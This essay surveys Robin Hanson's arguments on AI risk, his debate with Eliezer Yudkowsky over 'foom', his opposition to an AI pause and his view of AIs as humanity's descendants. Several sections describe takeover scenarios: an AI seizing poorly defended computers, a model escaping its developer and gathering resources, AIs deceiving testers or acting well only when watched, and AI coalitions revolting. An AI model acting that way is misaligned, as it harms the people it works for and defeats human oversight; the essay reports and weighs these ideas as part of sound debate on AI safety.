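# Robin Hanson on the Infinite Loops podcast: AI as descendants, the case against a pause, and cultural drift

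## The interview, its date and its setting

The economist Robin Hanson reportedly appeared around 2023 on Infinite Loops, an interview podcast that the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy hosts. Hanson works at George Mason University in Virginia and has written about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence since the 1990s. He doubts that advanced AI will wipe out humanity, opposes halting its development, and regards artificial minds as humanity's descendants, or "mind children", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. His longest-standing opponent on these questions is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The interview is part of a public disagreement about AI that the two men have had since 2008, when both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias.

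A few terms recur in the interview. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. The doom argument, which Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to spread, holds that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to align such a system and people could not stop it. Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued longest over "foom", in which one AI system rapidly improves itself and surpasses all rivals. An AI pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training more capable systems. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson specialises in ems and was writing about them long before chatbots became a public concern.

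### Hanson and O'Shaughnessy

Hanson worked in computing before he turned to economics. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he holds master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His papers include work on Bayesian classification, a statistical way of sorting data into groups, so he had worked on machine learning before he began to forecast its economic effects. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, until it closed in 2024.

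His main contribution to economics is the prediction market, which he has worked on since 1988. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. They buy if they think the event is more likely than the price implies and sell if they think it is less likely, so the price settles near their joint estimate of the probability. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 per cent. Obscure questions attract few traders, so Hanson worked out how a sponsor could subsidise a market to give well-informed people something to win by taking part. He helped design an internal market at the software firm Xanadu in 1990 and a public one on the web, the Foresight Exchange, from 1994. He wants to extend the method to government through "futarchy", in which voters decide what they want and betting markets estimate which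 policies would achieve it.

One of these projects, the Policy Analysis Market, made him briefly notorious. He was a principal architect of it from 2001 to 2003. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, intended it for trading on political and military developments in the Middle East, but the Pentagon cancelled it after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a running list of his press coverage, counts 105 articles on the affair that mention him and at least 400 more that do not.

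Two books brought him a wider readership. *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before other human-level AI, and uses standard economics and social science to work out how they would live and work. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, argues that people do much of what they do from hidden selfish motives, such as showing off or signalling loyalty, which they conceal from themselves as well as from others. Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen interviewed him in February 2018 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, and began by reciting the theory's slogans, including that politics is not about policy and medicine is not about health. Astronomers and science journalists know Hanson for the "Great Filter", his name for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread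 visibly through space.

O'Shaughnessy made his name in finance. His book *What Works on Wall Street* tests stock-picking rules against decades of market data and has gone through several editions. Barry Ritholtz, who interviewed him on Masters in Business (2025), credits the book with influencing several generations of quantitative investors. He sold his firm, O'Shaughnessy Asset Management, to Franklin Templeton in 2021 and started O'Shaughnessy Ventures in 2023, as Clearer Thinking's *Avoiding major investment mistakes* (2025) recounts. The newer company runs fellowships, a publishing house and the podcast.

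Infinite Loops began in 2019 and comes out on Thursdays. According to Play Podcasts' *Infinite Loops*, the median episode lasts an hour and 17 minutes, and the show's busiest year was 2023, with 57 episodes. The conversations range widely, and O'Shaughnessy likes to end by asking guests what they would do as emperor of the world. AI comes up often, usually with guests who welcome it. In November 2023 he discussed possible AI futures with Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher whom the show introduces as a techno-optimist. In February 2024 the essayist Rohit Krishnan returned to discuss his book on AI for decision makers, along with regulation and open-source models, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast Infinite Loops*. Hanson would have had a sympathetic host, though one who enjoys optimism may press an optimist less hard than Yudkowsky would.

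### Dating the episode

The Infinite Loops archive lists no interview with Hanson for April 2023, between June 2023 and late April 2024, or from about June 2025 to May 2026, although the listings omit episode 166, from June 2023. Hanson's own press list, which runs to about September 2023, doesn't include the show either. The only trace of him on the show is his blog post "Futarchy Details", which appears in the reading list for an August 2024 episode with the writer Gurwinder Bhogal. The interview's title, date, length and contents are therefore unknown, and the arguments people connect with it have to be drawn from Hanson's other interviews and writings.

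The subject matter is a weak clue to the interview's date. Some descriptions of the interview have Hanson discussing cultural drift, his term for change in a society's basic values that selection no longer keeps adaptive. His press list for 2022 and 2023 has a heading for fertility, with conversations in November 2022 and August 2023, but no title that mentions cultural drift. According to the university's later profile, Hanson came to see cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in births. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* covers a full episode on cultural drift. In it, Rutt introduces Hanson as a research associate of the Oxford institute that closed in 2024, which suggests that the episode was recorded no later than about that year. Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, still called it Hanson's latest research topic. He made that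 transcript with Google's Gemini 3.0, so it dates from late 2025 at the earliest.

A long exchange about cultural drift would therefore fit 2024 or later better than spring 2023. This inference is loose, since a guest can raise an idea well before anyone puts it in a title. The AI part of the supposed interview, however, matches what Hanson was arguing almost weekly in spring 2023.

### The spring of 2023

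OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a dispute that had mostly occupied blogs and small institutes reached a general audience. In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and told its hosts, David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams, that he expected AI to kill everyone and saw little prospect of preventing it. The interview reached an audience far beyond the show's usual listeners. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania admitted that it took him aback. Yudkowsky sounded exasperated at having to explain yet again something he considered obvious, a manner that Hanania found oddly charming and thought helped explain his success.

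Hanania responded by interviewing Hanson. Their conversation came out on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Hanson's arguments were a reply to Yudkowsky, made before anyone had publicly put forward a concrete proposal for a pause.

Eight days later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the proposal in an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, and developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve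 Wozniak, and thousands of others followed. No leading laboratory stopped training in response.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. A week after it appeared, he explained in *Time* that it asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Hanson therefore faced two demands that spring, one for a delay of months and one for a ban with no end date, and an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the other.

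The institute behind the letter had hosted Hanson on its podcast in November 2022 for an episode on predicting the future of AI. That episode is the only 2022 item under "On AI Risk" in the George Mason University press list, compared with 22 items from 2023. Some of the 2023 items are news stories that mention him in passing, but the following were conversations, most of them long.

| Date in 2023 | With | Title or programme |
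|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Richard Hanania | Waiting for the Betterness Explosion |
| 7 April | Logan Bartlett | A.I. Is Not Going to Kill Us |
| 17 April | David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams | Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong (Bankless) |
| 30 April | James Miller | Hanson on AI Risk |
| 3 May | Katja Grace | AI Risk Convos |
| 9 May | Zvi Mowshowitz | AI Risk Convos |
| 9 May | William Eden | AI Risk Convos |
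| 10 May | Scott Aaronson | Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future |
| 10 May | Divia Eden and Ronny Fernandez | Mutual Understanding |
| 12 May | Roman Yampolskiy | AI Risk Convos |
| 12 May | Jaan Tallinn | Should We Pause A.I.? (Reason) |
| 15 May | David Orban | Balancing AI Risks and Benefits |
| 17 August | Daniel Faggella | Intensive vs. Laissez-Faire Approaches to AI Governance |

In the Bankless episode of 17 April, Hanson replied directly to what Yudkowsky had told the show's hosts two months earlier. In May he turned from sympathetic or neutral interviewers to people who could argue back. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent machine. Mowshowitz writes a long-running newsletter on AI and takes the danger of extinction very seriously. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was then on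 leave at OpenAI to work on safety. On 12 May the magazine *Reason* matched Hanson with Tallinn for a debate on the pause. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was one of the people behind the letter as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

Grace had known Hanson's views for longer. She founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, and two of its researchers, Asya Bergal and Robert Long, had interviewed him in September 2019. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told them it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would understand the problem better later and that money or talent spent on it now was lost to other uses, so anyone who wanted early action needed to give a compelling reason, and he had not heard one.

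That argument was about timing, and it weakened as capable AI came closer. By the spring of 2023 capable systems were on the market and researchers could study them directly, which was roughly what Hanson had wanted to wait for. He could have concluded that it was time for a large effort, but he continued to oppose a halt, and he needed reasons that did not depend on AI being far away. The journalist Tom Edwards summarized the most provocative of these reasons in a headline on 22 August 2023, writing that AIs would be "our kids, not our killers".

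## Why Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly take over

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect machines to surpass people at almost everything one day, and neither expects those machines to keep human values unchanged. But Yudkowsky thinks the decisive part of this change will happen once, in one place, too fast for anyone to correct it. Hanson expects many firms to build many systems over a longer period, with time to find and fix mistakes. He spent much of his time in interviews in the spring of 2023 defending that view.

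### The doom argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky worked out their positions in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts on Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate between the two, and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards.

Yudkowsky starts by observing that intelligence gave one species control of the planet. He argues that an AI that is good at designing AI can improve itself, and that each improvement makes it better at finding the next. In the debate he called this "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Evolution made brains cleverer over millions of years, but those brains could not redesign themselves as an AI could.

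Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement takes 12 months, and every later round takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the round before. Then n rounds take

12 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) months.

If r is one half, the total stays below 24 months however many rounds there are. If r is 1, ten rounds take ten years. If r is above 1 because the system uses up the easy gains first, progress slows down. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but Yudkowsky thinks they are far above human level. His technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of these returns as the main open question, and he expects them to be large enough for foom.

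A system on the steep part of that curve would also pull further ahead of its rivals, since a small head start keeps growing. Yudkowsky suggested in the debate that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

The AI's goals would probably not be the ones its makers intended. Yudkowsky's example, as Hanania retold it to Hanson, is that nobody knows how to get a computer to make a molecule-by-molecule copy of a strawberry without destroying the world. Hanson compared the problem to instructing a new housekeeper. Normally an employer gives rough instructions, sees what goes wrong and corrects them. With foom, the employer has to write down every instruction in advance and can't correct any of them later.

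Finally, such a system would gain by removing humans, even if it bore them no malice. People use land, energy and matter that it could use for other purposes, and they might switch it off or build a competitor. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* repeats the well-known line that people consist of atoms the AI "can use for something else".

Asterisk was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave the argument its present form. Yudkowsky had little hope left by then. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". According to the summary in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that life on Earth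 will end if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than humans at everything. Asterisk's reviewer finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell the story that circulated online between 2005 and 2008.

The book's newer material is about how companies now make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system's goals need not match what the score rewarded, much as evolution favoured people who ate calories but left them with a taste for artificial sweeteners. The book's argument also depends less on how fast AI improves than the 2008 posts did. In its central story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and gathers money, computers and human helpers before it becomes vastly more intelligent. Even a complete refutation of foom would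 therefore not refute the whole book.

### Many small gains, many firms

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

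The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never came close to taking over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

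Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because a mouse helps a programmer a little but leaves the programmer's brain unchanged. Hanson wrote back that he was not sure he understood "recursivity" and didn't see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools. Neither has changed his position much since.

By 2023 Hanson had a fuller account of why gains come in small pieces, which he took from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat pictured knowledge as a hierarchy running from the very abstract to the very specific. A discovery near the top, such as thermodynamics, applies almost everywhere, but most useful knowledge is near the bottom, such as the melting point of an alloy or the layout of one power plant. People built steam engines first and worked out thermodynamics to explain them. An AI that reasoned brilliantly would still have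 to collect the specific knowledge, and much of that comes only from trying things in the real world, which is slow. Hanson told Hanania that doubling the number of researchers does not double economic growth, so making researchers work twice as fast would not double it either.

He applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, machinery that places every atom where its designer wants it. Stories of a sudden AI takeover often include it because an AI that had to build tank factories would need years. Hanson accepts that physics permits such machines, but he doubts that calculation alone would produce the first one. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disagrees, saying that a good enough reasoner would need only a tiny amount of observational data, though nobody has run an experiment that would settle the question.

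Hanson also often says that a large company is already a kind of superintelligence. Walmart can do far more than any individual and constantly tries to improve itself, yet it improves slowly and competitors limit it. The comparison is weaker than he makes it sound, because Walmart cannot copy its best manager ten thousand times or edit its employees' brains. One reader in the LessWrong thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* observed that the standard training method for neural networks does something close to editing brains. It adjusts every part of the system towards a single objective, as if Microsoft's chief executive could wire the share price directly into his staff's neurons.

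His argument about competitors holds up better. In 2008 he listed the conditions that put the best firm in a field far ahead of the second best. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when firms depend on one another for inputs, share standards and let information leak. He thought such leaks explained why farming and industry had spread to so many people, and he expected information about AI to leak too.

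### Precedents

In *AI risk, again*, a blog post of 3 March, Hanson (2023) compared foom with the history of innovation. He argued that almost every innovation has been tiny relative to the world economy. He allowed that the arrival of humans, farming and industry were exceptions, and that each may have rested on a single breakthrough. Even then, he argued, large parts of the world rose together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

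A LessWrong reader disputed the history, roughly estimating that humans began as a few thousand individuals in East Africa, that farming began with between 100,000 and a million people in Mesopotamia, and that industry began with a few million in Britain. The other human species are gone, and so are nearly all hunter-gatherers. The spread of humans looks very much like a small group displacing everyone else.

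On Bankless, Hanson predicted that foom's defenders would dismiss the last few centuries as irrelevant and accept only the rise of the human brain, and perhaps of life itself, as comparisons. He had conceded in 2008 that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. So the record contains two or three events in which one lineage won outright and two in which the gains spread, and whether one AI takes over depends on which kind of event AI resembles. Hanson's statistics show that an innovation picked at random will almost certainly not cause a takeover, but they are a poor guide to a technology that automates innovation.

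### Catching problems in time

Hanson expects owners to notice if an AI system begins to go wrong. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that AI suppliers test and watch their systems closely, because testing is cheap and failures embarrass them and leave them paying for damage. Customers also drop products that misbehave. In his view, a failure would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from shareholders, which is bad for those involved but usually harmless to the rest of the world. Economists have long studied how owners keep control of the people who act for them, and Hanson says none of this research shows that smarter agents are harder to control.

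Hanson illustrated the point to Hanania with a program that schedules taxis. For the doom argument to work, he said, the program must also be thinking about conquering the world without its programmers noticing, even though they inspect the code and run variations of it. *AI risk, again* argues that past economic transitions suggest the one AI brings will last about a decade, which Hanson considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to find trouble. His critics on LessWrong replied that three earlier transitions are far too few to predict the length of a fourth.

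The taxi example is also dated, because programmers cannot find a modern system's intentions by reading its code. Training leaves those intentions spread across billions of numbers. In the Quillette essay, Hanson grants that AIs may deceive people when they can get away with it, but he answers that humans do too, which is why employers test for deception. Testing works as long as the tester can tell a well-behaved system from one that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested.

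AI could also cause harm without taking over. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What are reasonable AI fears?*, which excerpts Hanson's essay, imagined a government ordering an AI to cripple an enemy's infrastructure in a crisis. The AI follows the order exactly and its owners notice everything, but the attack still kills millions and provokes a similar one in return.

### What "less than 1 per cent" refers to

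On Bankless, Hanson listed the steps in the foom story. One system among many is set to improve itself. It finds a much faster way to do this than anyone else has, and the method works across nearly all tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Its owners do not notice. The system turns from a tool into an agent with its own plans, its goals change radically, and it becomes strong enough to resist everyone. Hanson finds most of these steps unlikely, and the combination much more so.

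The invented figures below show the effect. The middle column gives the chance of each assumption on its own, and the right-hand column gives its chance if all the assumptions above it have come true.

| Assumption | Taken separately | If those above hold |
|---|---|---|
| One project finds a vastly faster way to improve AI | 20% | 20% |
| It works on nearly all tasks and does not run out | 30% | 80% |
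| Rivals fail to copy it in time | 30% | 70% |
| The system becomes an agent | 50% | 90% |
| Its goals change radically | 40% | 90% |
| Its owners fail to notice or to stop it | 30% | 80% |
| **All six together** | **about 0.1%** | **about 7%** |

The arithmetic in both columns is correct, but only the right-hand column follows the rule for events that depend on one another, which multiplies the chance of A by the chance of B given A to get the chance of both. A commenter on the same forum post applied this point to Hanson's list, arguing that a system able to improve itself would naturally produce sudden, large advances, so he should not count the two as separate unlikely events.

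Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, and concluded that he had a 2 per cent chance of winning it. Yudkowsky argues that people who do this forget how much each success should raise their estimate of the next, avoid giving any step a probability near 1, and leave out other routes to the same result. He thinks many routes lead to extinction, so survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If it required four, each with an even chance, its probability would be about 6 per cent. Either side can make the other's outcome look improbable by treating its own as the default, so multiplying probabilities cannot settle the dispute.

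Hanson's low estimates cover only Yudkowsky's particular scenario. Hanania asked him for the chance that Yudkowsky "is completely right" and that everyone's heads will explode in the near future. Hanson said "less than 1%", but did not say whether it was below 0.1 per cent when Hanania pressed him. A month later, in the Quillette essay, he put the foom scenario at "much less than one percent" overall. Neither figure includes wars fought with AI, violent revolts by coalitions of AIs (which he calls possible in the same essay) or the slow displacement of humans (which he thinks likely).

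### Why he expects a long wait

Hanson's doubts about foom are separate from his forecast that human-level AI is far off, though he often gives them together. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, his answer to a magazine's survey from the early 2020s, he gave a median date of about 2150. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and he offered to bet on it. A later conversation on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution has a chapter on reaching that level within 60 to 90 years.

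Hanson projects the future of automation from its past pace. For years he asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent, which at a steady pace implies 200 to 400 years to cover the whole distance. He and Keller Scholl also examined expert ratings of how automated 832 American occupations were between 1999 and 2019. They found that the job features that predicted automation did not change over those two decades, and they saw no sign of a revolution in automation.

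Hanson prefers to judge AI by how much it earns, and demonstrations and test scores impress him much less. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. He would start to worry when AI's share became large. He left graduate school for Silicon Valley in the early 1980s because he had read that AI was about to take over, and he counts a similar burst of excitement every thirty years or so since the 1930s. In the 1960s, researchers thought a machine able to play chess could do anything.

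Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that if human-level AI came from a single advance, with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half per cent chance of arriving each year, which is enough to justify preparing now. But if it needs thousands of small advances and the field is perhaps halfway there, he said, the chance of finishing in the next five years is far smaller.

### The evidence of 2026

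In the same conversation, Hanson called veteran researchers the best guide to how close AI was, and said they agreed that it was not close. Expert opinion no longer supports him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mainstream estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a date as late as the 2050s seems plausible only to people who expect current methods to fail. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, says he has conservative instincts but doubts that they still favour long timelines. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. He had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

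Hanson can discount the benchmark, and others share his suspicion. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of benchmarks to forecast job automation "fundamentally flawed". Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the year's evidence of acceleration and found it less decisive than it looks. He thinks the gap between clean tasks and messy real ones remains one of the biggest unresolved questions.

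Revenue is harder for Hanson to dismiss, because it is close to the measure he chose. The Effective Altruism Forum's version of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts OpenAI's growth in 2025 at 200 to 300 per cent and Anthropic's at around 800 per cent. By Todd's count, the two companies together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is less than 0.1 per cent of a world economy of well over $100 trillion, so Hanson is still right that AI's share is tiny, but he is wrong that it rises slowly. If the share tripled every year, it would pass 10 per cent in under five years. Growth may be slower than that. *Fortune* reported in November that Anthropic's growth had slowed from about 144 per cent a quarter to 47 per cent, and in December that OpenAI's revenue had barely moved in two months.

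Economists disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. Anton Korinek, now at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Charles Jones of Stanford thinks the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the rest. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of a paper he finished before taking a paid post at Anthropic, he expects these tasks to slow the effect of AI without preventing a profound change over decades. Jones's view gives Hanson some support on the pace of economic change, but none for a date as late as 2150.

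The most direct evidence on foom concerns AI's part in AI research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* in November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to *Decrypt*, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview released on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The company may have changed its assessment, or Kavukcuoglu may not have meant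 a measurable speed-up.

In the postscript to his March 2023 blog post, Hanson wrote that a system would need great skill at designing and testing new AI architectures before it could even attempt foom. AI now contributes to that work, so Yudkowsky can fairly claim that the feedback loop exists. But a single doubling of pace does not show that each round will be shorter than the last, which the sum at the start of the argument requires. METR's finding also covers well-specified tasks, which machines handle best.

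So far, no firm has a large lead, which supports Hanson's view. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the two were released within about ten days of each other. But Hanson had counted on leaks to keep leads small, and Anthropic tried to prevent one by redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A three-month lead also matters more when AI progresses twice as fast.

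Past errors don't rule out either man being right. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), from *The Guardian*, notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be correct. Hanson has turned mostly to culture and morality, the subjects of nearly all twelve posts he published on *Overcoming Bias* between 18 September and 26 October 2026. None of the titles gives a new date for human-level AI, and only one, "Don't Other AIs", mentions AI.

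## Why Hanson calls AIs descendants and opposes a pause

Hanson doubts that AI will take over suddenly. But according to Hanania's summary of their March 2023 interview, he expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually and to be very unlike people, though it should have something in common with them at first. Hanson regards this as having descendants, though many people would call it defeat, and he thinks those who share his view have little reason to stop it.

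### From Moravec to Hanson

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, then at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that within a century machines would become as complex as people and then surpass them. He thought people could take pride in such offspring. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the earth, but that they would be our children.

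Hanson was thinking about AI in family terms long before ChatGPT. The post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* reproduces his reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, in which he treated the fear of unfriendly AI as a conflict between generations. He disliked their wish to fix the values of later minds in advance, though he conceded that it "deserves to be among the range of responses considered". He used Moravec's phrase "mind children" at the end of his April 2023 essay for Quillette, and that August he explained the idea most fully in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). Moravec used the phrase mostly to describe what was coming, while Hanson also uses it to argue about how people should treat AI now.

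### The argument

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from April 2023, Hanson assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years bring now. People could then live alongside human descendants who are more powerful than they are and who, like AIs, are "unaligned", with values they find repellent.

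Hanson then argues that AIs are descendants too. He uses "genes" for whatever codes for a creature's behaviour and passes to its successors, and by that definition most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Companies give AIs human tendencies so that the AIs can work among people. Hanson's list of these tendencies includes awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, markets, law, democracy and liberty. AIs that help to build later AIs would tend to pass them on. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a blog post apparently from mid-2026, he adds that AIs trained on human texts are acquiring some respect for their ancestors.

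In a collection of short essays by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), Hanson describes two basic attitudes that he thinks evolution gave creatures towards one another. They feel rivalry towards those who compete with them now, and they nurture those who will come from them, even when the young turn out strange and win arguments. He gives the example of space settlement, where he sees little sense in taking sides against settlers who don't exist yet and would be humanity's descendants as much as the people on Earth. Someone might still want to keep everybody on Earth for fear that the settlers would one day outnumber those who stayed behind and might even kill them. He thinks people who fear human-level AI are making the same mistake.

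The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructed the argument in January 2024. With Hanson's account of cultural inheritance added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity's descendants will come to hold values foreign to people today, with or without AI.
2. AIs inherit much of human culture, so they are descendants too.
3. AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill or rob the people who came before them, or to make the future worthless.
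4. Anyone who fears AIs much more than future humans is therefore reacting to their difference, which Hanson calls "othering".

*Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson comparing such fears to the fear of letting in too many immigrants or of giving the young too much freedom to question tradition. His argument depends most on its third step, because someone can accept the first two and still think AIs far more dangerous than grandchildren. Hanson tried to shift the burden of proof in a postscript to his April post. He argued that anyone who thinks AIs much worse aligned must also think that human descendants, even with their culture changing many times faster than now, would be much less likely to kill their elders, and he asked his readers how sure they were of that.

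### Law, property and trade

Hanson does not rely on AIs being fond of people. In his April essay for Quillette, he wrote that economists do not see kindness as the main reason humans so rarely rob and kill one another. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone planning to seize other people's property has to recruit allies, who should worry that a successful grab would make it easier to rob them next. He observed that working adults could overpower retirees and take their savings, but they don't.

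He would bring AIs into the same arrangement and let them own themselves, partly because slaves have a reason to revolt. He also thinks owning them would earn little. If an AI worker produces goods worth *w* a year and costs *c* to run, its owner gains *w* − *c*. Firms can copy such workers cheaply and will keep adding copies as long as *w* is above *c*. The extra supply pushes *w* down towards *c*, so the owner would give up almost no profit by freeing the AI.

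The same competition would push down human wages, and most people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson proposes "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. The policy would be backed by a worldwide portfolio of the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. He thinks this would be more reliable than a basic income paid from local taxes, since the new wealth might be concentrated in a few places. Where AI failures could hurt outsiders more than the firms responsible, he would extend legal liability and perhaps require the firms to carry insurance.

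Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted, because laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the physical power. One reader of his essay defended Hanson, noting that clever people could probably defeat everyone else but have never formed a side. A plotting AI would likewise have to confide in other AIs, any of which might expose it. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. The defence works better for AIs from competing firms than for thousands of copies of one model, which share whatever faults their training produced. The comparison with pensioners also has a weakness, because workers expect to grow old and need the same protection, whereas no AI expects to become human.

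### Objections to the family tree

Some critics reject the word "descendant" itself. A commenter on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* noted that we could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our child, but nobody would treat it like one. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson overlooks a basic distinction when he says AIs are literally descendants. Parental feeling evolved because children carry their parents' DNA, and people did not evolve an instinct to make sacrifices for whatever picks up their language and manners.

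Hanson also concedes more than he needs to in his space example. He allows that hostility to space settlement could make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly there. Most parents could object to AI on the same grounds, since their children will be human. He also accepts that rivalry can be reasonable once both groups exist, so his argument weakens once human-level AI arrives.

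An artificial successor might also have no experiences at all. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* saw this as the moral difference between AIs and future humans, who will feel joy and pain. The commenter argued that an AI might pursue its goals at the cost of human happiness without making anyone better off. In the April essay Hanson declined to speculate about when AIs might become conscious, because it would not much affect his analysis. That is fair for the economics, since wages do not depend on what a worker feels, but a child's capacity to feel matters a great deal to a parent deciding whether to make way for it. Carlsmith adds that Hanson seldom says how alien would be too alien, though Hanson seems to expect competition to produce a varied world that keeps some legacy of the present one.

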